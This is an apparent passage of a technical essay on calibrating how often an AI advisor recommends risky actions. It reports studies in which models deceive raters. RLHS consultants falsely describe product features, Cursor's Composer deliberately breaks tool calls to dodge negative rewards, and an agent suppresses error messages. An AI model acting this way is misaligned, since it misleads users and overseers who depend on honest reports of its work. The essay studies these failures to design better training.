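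The calculation requires a fairly sharp cutoff. With the three patient groups from earlier and a KL penalty of strength 1, raising the success reward from 2 to 3 adds recommendations that succeed 56% of the time. This is far above either cutoff because the penalty spreads the added recommendations over all three groups. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue more generally that the validity of such tests depends on how closely decisions follow the outcomes.

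### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named the other gap, unobserved outcomes, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge grants bail. Because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are known, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

Outcomes are missing only for the risks that people decline. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could check whether a borrower had repaid when its loan officers had approved a loan that the AI system would have rejected. But when the officers had rejected an applicant the system would have approved, there was no loan, so there was no repayment to check.

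A stricter system can therefore be tested on old data. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) did this with about 169,000 code suggestions that GitHub Copilot had shown to 535 programmers. They trained a model to predict which suggestions a programmer would accept, and calculated that it could hide 53% of all suggestions, of which 91% would have been rejected. By those figures, the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few of the hidden suggestions that programmers would have accepted.) The same data could not show what would have happened if Copilot had made more suggestions.

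A larger success bonus makes an advisor recommend more patients, including some whose outcomes were never recorded. Suppose the hospital has outcomes only for the 500 patients in every 1,000 whom the advisor recommended with a cutoff of 0.5. The developer trains new versions with different payments and runs them on the old cases to see which patients they would recommend.

| Risk rate of the new version | Recommended patients without an outcome | Hit rates consistent with the record | Actual hit rate if p is evenly spread |
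|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 100 | 63–79% | 70% |
| 80% | 300 | 47–84% | 60% |
| 100% | 500 | 38–88% | 50% |

A reward model trained on this record will still produce an estimate for every patient. Suppose it predicts success from a health score, and the recorded patients all score above 50 and have a success rate, in percent, equal to their score. The reward model extends this line below 50, but the true success rate there falls by three percentage points for each point the score drops. If the developer raises the success reward from 1 to 1.5, the advisor adds patients with scores between 40 and 50. The reward model predicts that 45% of them will do well, but only 35% do. Testing the model on the recorded patients could not have exposed this error, because its predictions matched their success rates exactly.

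Estimates can also be wrong for patients whose records match those of earlier patients with known outcomes. Suppose half of the patients with the same test results looked strong to their doctors and the other half looked frail. The treatment works for 70% of the strong patients and 30% of the frail ones, and the doctors gave it only to the strong. If nobody recorded how the patients looked, the reward model will predict a 70% success rate for the whole group, but an advisor that recommends the treatment to all of them will succeed only half the time. The bank's default model in Agarwal and Ben-David's experiment failed for much the same reason.

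More data of the same kind won't make up for the missing signals and outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision makers saw more than the records contain, the data generally give only a range for an algorithm's performance. An exact answer requires assuming that the choice of cases was as good as random once the recorded facts are taken into account, and that every kind of case had some chance of being chosen. A strict cutoff violates the second assumption because patients below it had no chance of being chosen.

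Differences between decision makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts from the cases that the most permissive decision maker accepted and examines how an algorithm would do by rejecting more of them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a person whom one official turned down might by chance have reached a more lenient one. A hospital whose doctors differ in caution could learn from the outcomes of the least cautious doctors' patients, if patients reach doctors more or less at random. A single AI model that advises everyone removes this variation.

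### Mistakes that never come to light

The gaps in the record persist even when the developer keeps retraining on new outcomes. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1990s as the apple tasting problem. As *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains, a learner judges apples by appearance and finds out whether one was good only by tasting it.

If a reward model overestimates how well a treatment works for a group of patients, the advisor recommends it to them, some of them do badly, and the new data correct the estimate. If the model underestimates how well it works, the advisor stops recommending it to that group and no new data arrive. Suppose the treatment works for 55% of patients with a rare condition, the cutoff for recommending it is 50%, and the hospital has treated 20 of them. There is a 25% chance that fewer than half of the 20 did well. A reward model based on such a result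 will put the whole group below the cutoff, and there will be no new data to move it back.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that such a learner can fail permanently. In its example, one case in ten is of a type that has nothing in common with the rest and whose true value is slightly above the cutoff. With constant probability, the initial sample puts the estimate for that type below the cutoff, and the loss then grows with every further case. Because overestimates disappear and underestimates remain, a success bonus calibrated on the first version of the reward model would tend to produce too low a risk rate later.

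Their remedy adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, so the learner accepts an unfamiliar case unless it is confident that the case is below the cutoff. They guarantee that cutting the average loss to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as many cases with this method, compared with 1,000 times as many for a learner that accepts everyone for a while and then stops learning. The margin also raises the risk rate. If the cutoff is 0.5 and the margin for some group is 0.1, the advisor recommends the treatment to patients in that group with estimates as low as 0.4. As the margin shrinks, the hospital would see the rate fall even though the bonus had stayed the same.

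### When acceptance counts as success

Even a recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the one that matters. Cursor rewarded its Tab model for accepted suggestions, but a programmer may reject good code while busy with something else. In an earlier study, Mozannar and his co-authors asked 21 programmers to label what they were doing at each moment. A model given these labels predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% for a model without them. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on what the programmer is doing, as well as on the quality of the code.

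Mozannar and colleagues also suspected that rewarding acceptance would favour short fragments. If each line of a ten-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion has a 35% chance. Assuming programmers accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, with a reward of 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection, the average reward is 0.65 for showing only the first line and 0.10 for showing all ten.

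To test this, they took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off after every possible token, and used a model of acceptance to select the best fragment. When the model was given only the problem description, the selected fragments were spread almost evenly over all lengths. When it was also given the first few lines of the solution, the selected fragment ended in the first fifth of the code for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. Since every solution was correct, the full code would have been the most useful suggestion.

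This experiment ranked fragments and did not train a model to write them. The preference may also come partly from Copilot, whose suggestions in the data may have been short. But the experiment shows how a bonus can produce the intended rate of suggestions while each suggestion becomes less useful. A later outcome, such as whether an edit stays in the code, can be a better stand-in. Jackson and colleagues judge Cursor's agent, Composer, partly by this measure and report a 2.28% improvement in it after training on real use.

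### Ratings before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm results from rating advice before the outcome is known. They trained AI consultants to advise customers on products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the consultant could see the features of three products but the customer could not. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how cheap it was compared with the cheapest suitable one. Buying is thus the risky action, with payoffs close to those in the hospital examples.

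A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, providing 10,000 comparisons for training in each task. In ordinary training, it compared them right after the conversations ended. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it first saw a simulation of what followed, such as whether the purchased television had the required resolution. With ordinary training, customers' satisfaction right after the conversation rose steadily while their true score fell below zero. One consultant claimed that two televisions had a resolution that neither had.

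Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of consultant on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants couldn't tell the two consultants apart until they learned whether the product met their needs. They did worse on average with the consultant trained on immediate ratings than if they had bought nothing.

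Immediate ratings reward the consultant for the customer's belief in success, which the consultant can raise just by talking. Hindsight makes the payment depend on the true p again, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the consultant told the customer. Even an inaccurate simulation gives the consultant no reason to mislead, although its errors still bias the cutoff. The method also requires enough information to run the simulation. A product list is enough to work out whether a television has the right resolution, but simulating a treatment requires a good estimate of whether it works, which the hospital lacks for untreated patients.

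Customers who bought nothing in the experiment learned nothing more before giving their second rating, so a consultant could also have avoided bad hindsight ratings by talking them out of buying. The true score of 0.43 indicates that this was not the main effect, since a consultant who prevented every purchase would have scored 0.

### Actions that leave no record

Cursor's Composer, which calls tools to do things like read files or run commands, learned a more direct way to avoid negative rewards. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

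In a simple example, this could lead the model to avoid every task. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, the chance of success p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training compares each reward with the average of the recorded ones. Discarding an attempt then has the same effect as giving it exactly the average reward. If the model attempts every task, the average is 0, so training favours making a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded, whenever p is below 50%. Without those tasks in the record, the average rises to 0.5, and training favours a broken call whenever p is below 75%. The threshold then rises to 87.5%, and continues rising until the model avoids every task. Holmström's manager stopped investing in much the same way.

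The record would look excellent throughout. When the model breaks its calls on half of the tasks, its hit rate on the rest is 75%. If the company also leaves the discarded attempts out of its task count, the risk rate still appears to be 100%.

Jackson and colleagues solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. By monitoring Composer's behaviour, the company also found that it asked questions instead of making risky edits. Penalising every question would not have been a good fix, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. A developer who wants a certain risk rate therefore has to count every case the model received, including those that ended without a recommendation, and assign a reward to each way a case can end.

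### Raters who see only part of what happened

An advisor that can influence the record can also hide its failures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log contains no message about a program, a rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install the program. If the rater is too trusting, the agent learns in training to hide its errors.

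Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is general. They compare a policy that looks best to the raters but isn't with a truly best policy that looks worse. If the same events always produce the same observations, the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults. It may make the raters overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy does, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real performance to stop the raters from underestimating it, which they call overjustification. For example, an agent overjustifies when it fills the log with details the user doesn't want, just to prove that it did the work.

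Both faults would affect the hospital's bonus. Suppose raters give 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for safe advice, but they rely on reports that the advisor can withhold. When there is no report, they assume a hidden failure with probability h and safe advice otherwise, so hidden failures and safe advice both earn −h. In the general formula, u is −h and f is h, so the cutoff is zero and the advisor recommends the treatment to everyone, however suspicious the raters are. Greater suspicion lowers both rewards equally, and it gives a cautious advisor a reason to spend time proving that it recommended the standard treatment.

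A developer who knows what the raters believe can partly correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in two small simulated tasks with artificial raters. In the four settings they report, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings were also consistent with other goals.

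The same ambiguity can leave the hospital's cutoff undetermined. Suppose every failure goes unreported, and raters who see no report think a failure and safe advice equally likely. If they rate such cases −0.5, the developer learns only the average of the values they place on a failure and on safe advice. A failure could be worth −1 and safe advice 0, which implies a cutoff of 50%. The values could also be −1.4 and 0.4, which implies 75%, or −0.5 for both, which implies zero. More ratings from the same raters, however many, would not show which values are right. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings of this kind with a few expensive ones from raters who see everything.

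### Testing the advice that the advisor rejected

The hospital could observe some of the missing outcomes by giving the new treatment to a few randomly chosen patients for whom the advisor recommended the standard one. This idea goes back to the first work on apple tasting. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes one of the original algorithms, which tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise have rejected.

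Suppose again that p is evenly spread, the cutoff is 0.5, and the hospital gains 10 from a success and loses 10 from a failure. Out of 1,000 patients, the advisor rejects the treatment for 500. If the hospital treats a random tenth of them, about 12 or 13 of those 50 patients do well, and the hospital loses about 250, a tenth of the 2,500 it gains from the advisor's ordinary recommendations. The hospital gets an unbiased sample of the patients missing from its records. If it gives each tested patient ten times the normal weight in the training data, their outcomes can represent those of all 500 rejected patients, though the reward model's estimates will be noisy at first.

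The hospital could save money by testing only patients with p between 0.4 and 0.5, the ones a slightly larger bonus would add. Each test would then cost 1 on average instead of 5. Estimating these patients' success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 tests, for a total cost of about 400. However, the advisor's own estimates determine who is tested. If the advisor wrongly puts a group of patients at 10%, the hospital will never test them, so it still needs to test a few patients who seem unpromising.

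Random tests are not always worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues describe a study of spam filters in which the original apple-tasting method did worse than simply learning from the messages the filter let through. The hospital would also need patients' consent and would have to justify giving them a treatment that its own advisor rates as worse for them.

Comparing two versions of the advisor is less intrusive. The hospital could randomly assign each patient to a version trained with a success reward of 1 or one trained with 1.5. The choice of version affects only the patients for whom the two give different recommendations. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) showing that the rates of acceptance and failure are enough to compare two systems in use, even though many outcomes remain unknown. If the version trained with 1.5 makes 100 more recommendations per 1,000 patients,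 with 45 more successes and 55 more failures, the hospital is worse off by 100. It can then reject the larger bonus without knowing how the treatment would have worked for the 400 patients whom neither version would have treated.

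## Can the rate be set without relying on the trained payment?

A hospital can compare two trained versions of its advisor, but it has to train both first, and nobody can calculate beforehand exactly what rate a new bonus will produce. A developer can instead state the payoffs in a finished model's prompt, apply an external cutoff to the model's confidence, or keep the trained bonus and adjust it whenever the measured rate misses the target.

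### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

If a model knew its own p and could work out a cutoff, one sentence in the prompt would be enough to set its behaviour. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models from 2024, using four-option multiple-choice questions. Refusing to answer earned 0. The table gives average scores on graduate-level science questions, scaled so that a perfect model earns 1.

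| Payoffs for a correct and a wrong answer | Ideal cutoff | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Decision split into three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 and −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| 4 and −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 and −1 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Stating the payoffs hardly helped. With the first two pairs of payoffs, the models would have done much better by refusing every question. With the last two, they should have answered every question, since even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, but they still refused some.

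The models could do the arithmetic. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions. When Wu and colleagues offered the same payoffs as a plain bet on one of four boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They seem to have failed to combine the calculation with answering a question and judging their answer. Asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate prompts improved the scores when the penalty for errors was high, but not enough to beat refusing every question.

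Newer models respond more to a stated cutoff. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated cutoffs of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more as the cutoff rose. With a stated cutoff of 50%, GPT-5's share of correct answers exceeded its share of wrong ones by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points when the prompt didn't mention scoring. But at 75% and 90%, all four models were still not cautious enough, and scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

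An instruction can easily push a model to an extreme, but getting the model to stop at a chosen point in between is harder. In the same study, GPT-5 mini answered 37% of the questions with no scoring information in the prompt and 98.5% when told never to abstain. The extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

Other researchers found almost no response to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and how often they abstained barely changed. Mohamadi and colleagues call the frontier models they prompted "effectively penalty-blind". The findings may differ partly because Kalai and colleagues' prompts state the cutoff, whereas a model given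 only a penalty has to work it out.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did get GPT-5 mini to respond to payoffs stated in the prompt. The prompt asked the model for its confidence, urged it to be truthful and humble, and offered payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. By the general formula, the cutoff is 70%. Adding the payoffs to the rest of the prompt lowered the share of questions answered from 76% to 56%, and only about a third of the dropped answers would have been right.

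The size of the penalty again made little difference. When Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, which moves the ideal confidence cutoff for answering from 70% to over 99%, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong in both cases. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect. But with a reward of 40 for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, the model should never answer, and it still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it was capable of giving. It seems to have responded to the payoffs as a general cue to be careful.

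### Why a high abstention rate is not compliance

The clearest evidence comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training, from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated threshold. Half of the prompts also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

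| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more often.

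With the extra line, the model abstains on 91% of questions at the 75% threshold and just as often when the rule is lenient. Someone who tested only the 75% threshold might wrongly conclude that the model was following a strict rule. Abstaining that often under the lenient rule would be correct if nearly every answer had less than an even chance of being right, but many had better chances. Using a recalibrated measure of the models' own confidence, Moon found that they could have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold and been right on 71% of those.

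Individual decisions can also be checked for consistency, because a model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at a threshold of 50% must also decline it at 90%. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change what a model believes, so some of these cases may not be errors.

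The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely their answers were to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer to a question, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the probability is 70%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. If it is 20% or 95%, the choice should be the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much more often the checkpoints gave the answer at the lower threshold in cases where the choice should change, and subtracted the same difference for cases where it should not. The average score was 0.037, where a model that ignored the threshold would score 0 and one that followed it perfectly would score 1.

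Some checkpoints' responses also depended on their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't fully isolate the use of the threshold. When Moon left out the question and described only an unnamed quiz answer, the average rose to 0.18, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding about plain bets. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 even with the question present. But with the extra line, its abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

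Small changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold. Abstention was 9% when the prompt combined the 75% rule with a request for a short reply, and 55% when it set no threshold but allowed the answer "I don't know". Zong and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions once the prompt invited it to admit uncertainty. Even a model that Moon trained to follow stated thresholds went from answering 1% of questions to over 90% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. A hospital that edited its prompt for style could therefore change the risk rate by accident.

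Moon's results cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The newest frontier models in any of these studies are the four that Kalai and colleagues queried in February 2026. None of the studies included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the current leading models follow a stated cutoff.

### Applying the cutoff outside the model

A model can have useful information about its chances of being right without using it to follow a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure each helped predict which questions the model would decline. A developer can therefore get a confidence score from the model and have a program compare it with the cutoff. The model makes a recommendation in every case, and the program shows it only if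 the score is high enough.

The score could be the model's stated confidence, but these numbers tend to cluster. The released version of OLMo 3 output a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers. Moon instead asked each model, in a new conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the score. These scores also need recalibration before they can be used as success probabilities. The developer collects cases with known outcomes and fits a curve from score to success rate. If answers with a score of 0.95 were right 60% of the time, the program uses 0.60 in place of 0.95.

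Raising an external cutoff can never raise the rate. Each case has its score before anyone chooses the cutoff, and every case above 0.9 is also above 0.5. A threshold in the prompt doesn't have this guarantee because the model reads it and may change its answer, its confidence or both.

Suppose the hospital wants its advisor to recommend the new treatment to 30% of patients, and ten recent patients have these recalibrated scores:

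0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55, 0.47, 0.38, 0.26, 0.14

Any cutoff from 0.71 up to just below 0.78 selects the top three, so the hospital could choose 0.75. If the scores are accurate, the expected hit rate is the average of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.78, which is 85%. The hospital needs outcome data only for the hit rate. It can find the cutoff that gives 30% by sorting the scores, and any score that ranks the patients will do.

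Ten patients are too few in practice, because a cutoff chosen this way would typically miss the target by about 13 percentage points on later patients. With 1,000 scores, the typical error is about 1.4 points. The program also has to update the cutoff as the patients change. If next month's ten all score 0.05 lower, only two exceed 0.75 and the rate falls to 20%. If the advisor gives half of its patients the same top score, no cutoff produces 30%, so the program would have to choose among them at random.

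### When the calibration cases differ from the new ones

Moon compared the external cutoff with the prompt that offered "I abstain", on questions from the same sources as the calibration data. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned the threshold value.

| Threshold | Answered with the prompt | Answered with the external cutoff | Hit rate with the external cutoff | Gain over always abstaining: prompt | Gain over always abstaining: external cutoff |
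|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external cutoff clearly changed the rate, as it must. It scored much higher than the prompt at 50%, but its advantage at 75% was too small to be certain. When both methods led to the same number of answers, Moon found no clear sign that the cutoff selected better questions than the prompt, so its gain at 50% probably came mainly from more questions being answered.

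The advantage could disappear on different questions. Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied them to PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and things. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored lower than it would have by abstaining on all of them. It also scored 0.071 below the prompt. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, but it still beat the prompt by 0.104 at a threshold of 50%. A hospital that calibrated its advisor on easy cases and then used it on hard ones would face the same problem as the program calibrated on TriviaQA.

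Recalibration doesn't necessarily need much data. In a separate test on OLMo 3, Moon scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −3 and an abstention as 0. The average score was −0.887 without recalibration, −0.042 after calibration on 100 answers and 0.023 after calibration on 200. Using all 2,540 available answers raised it only to 0.036. Wang and colleagues applied the ideal cutoff directly to stated confidence, without recalibration. On the hardest questions, all ten models did better this way than when they made their own decisions, but worse than if they had always abstained.

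### Training the advisor or training a checker

A developer with outcome data can use it to train the model's decisions or to improve the score behind an external cutoff. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. In one, reinforcement learning taught the model when to answer. In the other, a separately trained checker estimated whether an unchanged model's answer was right, and a program applied the cutoff. The table averages the results at cutoffs of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning did not use. At a cutoff t, a correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0.

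| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own recalibrated score | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | −0.031 |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | −0.023 |

The checker answered more of the TriviaQA questions and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method scored below 0, which is what a model scores by always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, so this is the same weakness that Moon found. Part of the shortfall comes from the automatic grader, which accepted only listed answers. In a partial review, a person found many correct answers that it had rejected. After the corrections, the checker still led on TriviaQA,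 and its NQ-Open score moved closer to zero but stayed negative.

The averages hide a large difference at the higher cutoff. At 65%, the model's own score and the checker each let through about 40% of the TriviaQA answers. At 85%, the checker let through 21%, but the model's own score was too weak a guide to put more than two of the 2,000 answers above the cutoff. A developer who improves the checker therefore has to reset the cutoff to keep the same rate, just as one who improves the reward model has to reset the bonus.

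Reinforcement learning gave much less control. When the stated cutoff rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell by only about two points, even in the version whose reward followed the stated cutoff. Terven and colleagues point out that when every reply in a group is an answer, the group provides no information about the cutoff for training. He and colleagues met the same obstacle.

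The comparison was uneven, since the checker learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used 504. Moon also notes that when the penalty was high, the models Mohamadi and colleagues trained separately for each penalty did better than an external cutoff. A developer who needs only one strict standard may still prefer to train the model to follow it.

### Rewards for honest confidence

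The developer could also train the model to state a confidence that needs little recalibration. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a reward from Kalai and colleagues' rule. If the same question were asked many times with different cutoffs t, a model that reported a confidence of r would answer whenever t was below r and abstain otherwise. Its best choice each time would be to answer only if p was above t, so its best report is r = p.

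Adding up the payoffs over all cutoffs gives a reward for a single report. If the developer weights each cutoff by 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one loses r². An honest model earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score, like the Brier score on its own, lacks this property. A correct answer earns log r and a wrong one earns log(1 − r), so an honest model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.61. It could earn almost 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence r near zero. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward they build by adding up cutoffs with nonnegative weights gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

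An incentive for honest reporting still doesn't guarantee useful reports. Moon used supervised training, without a reward, to teach OLMo 3 to imitate recalibrated confidence. Two of the three resulting models stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. Any external cutoff would accept nearly all of such a model's answers or nearly none. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

### A bonus that corrects itself

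A developer who wants the decision to stay inside the model can keep the success bonus and treat its size as something to find by trial and error. Let Q be the target risk rate and q the rate measured after the latest training run. The rule for the next run is

new b = b + η(Q − q)

where η, the step size, is a positive number that determines how strongly the bonus reacts. If the advisor recommends risk too rarely, the bonus rises. If it recommends risk too often, the bonus falls.

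This is a standard way to solve a problem with a constraint. Suppose that, before any bonus, a success earns s and a failure costs f, and the developer wants the highest average reward among all policies with a rate of Q. The best policy recommends risk in the share Q of cases with the highest p. Let c be the lowest p among them. The usual method adds a multiplier, λ, which works like a payment for every risky recommendation and is just large enough to make the last of these cases worthwhile:

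cs − (1 − c)f + λ = 0

With a success bonus instead, the last case is just worthwhile when

c(s + b) − (1 − c)f = 0

Comparing the two gives λ = cb. The success bonus b therefore has the same effect as the multiplier λ, but it must be 1/c times as large because the advisor earns it in only a share c of such cases. The update rule raises the multiplier when the rate is too low and lowers it when the rate is too high.

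Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a bonus of b, the cutoff is 1/(2 + b). The hospital wants a rate of 60%. The developer starts without a bonus and uses a step size of 4.

| Training run | Bonus | Cutoff | Measured rate | Change for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 4 × 0.100 = 0.400 |
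| After one update | 0.400 | 0.417 | 58.3% | 4 × 0.017 = 0.067 |
| After two updates | 0.467 | 0.405 | 59.5% | 4 × 0.005 = 0.022 |
| After three updates | 0.488 | 0.402 | 59.8% | |

The exact answer is a bonus of 0.5. The developer comes close to it without knowing how p is distributed or seeing any of its values.

How large the step can be depends on the cases, however. With a step of 15, the rate in this example would jump from 50% to 71%, then to 44%, then to 76%. Even the step of 4 is too large if the advisor moves to the hospital where G(p) = p². There, the same change in bonus shifts the rate much more, so the rate keeps swinging between about 57% and 63%. With a smaller step, the rate would settle, but this would take more training runs.

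Even when the rate doesn't settle, its average over many runs must approach the target as long as the bonus stays within limits. This is because the sum of all the misses equals the total change in the bonus divided by η. For example, with the three groups of patients and no KL penalty, no bonus reliably gives 50%, but the rule would alternate between rates of one third and two thirds and average 50%.

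The rule also assumes that the model responds to each change in the bonus, but a model that almost always answers or almost always abstains learns slowly. The rate then hardly moves while the rule keeps raising or lowering the bonus, and by the time the model responds, the bonus may be far from the right value. Limiting how far the bonus can move in one update reduces this risk.

For a human advisor with a career and no stake in the outcome, the rule can fail completely. In the earlier example, where the required bonus peaks just below 0.042, a hospital that aimed for 70% would raise the bonus past the peak, and the rate would climb to 100%. Lowering the bonus would not bring the rate back down, because any positive bonus would then sustain it.

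### Watching the rate and the hit rate

The self-adjusting bonus holds the rate by changing the standard of evidence. Suppose the 60% target has been reached with a cutoff of 0.4 and a hit rate of 70%. The hospital then starts to receive sicker patients, so low values of p become more common, with G(p) = 2p − p². With a fixed bonus, the rate would fall to 36% and the hit rate to 60%. The self-adjusting bonus instead rises from 0.5 to about 2.4, which lowers the cutoff to 0.23 and brings the rate back to 60%, but the hit rate falls to 48%. More than half of the patients who receive the new treatment now do badly, but the rule monitors only the rate, which is on target.

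Even random scores can produce the right rate, so a developer also has to track the hit rate, and should stop raising the bonus when the hit rate falls below an agreed minimum.

The same kind of correction works on an external cutoff, and it takes much less computation because it needs no new training run. The program raises the cutoff slightly when the recent recommendation rate is too high and lowers it when the rate is too low. This correction also does not take the hit rate into account.

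| Method | What it needs | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs stated in the prompt | A model that can work out a cutoff and apply it to its own confidence | General caution, with little control over the exact rate | The model reacts to the wording more than to the numbers |
| External cutoff at a fixed probability | A score for each case, and outcomes from similar cases for recalibration | The standard that each case must meet | New cases differ from the calibration cases, so the standard is wrong |
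| External cutoff that selects a fixed share | Recent scores that rank the cases | The rate | The hit rate can fall unnoticed, and tied scores block some rates |
| Self-adjusting bonus | Repeated training runs and a count of recommendations | The rate, after several runs | The rate swings if the steps are too large, and the hit rate can fall unnoticed |
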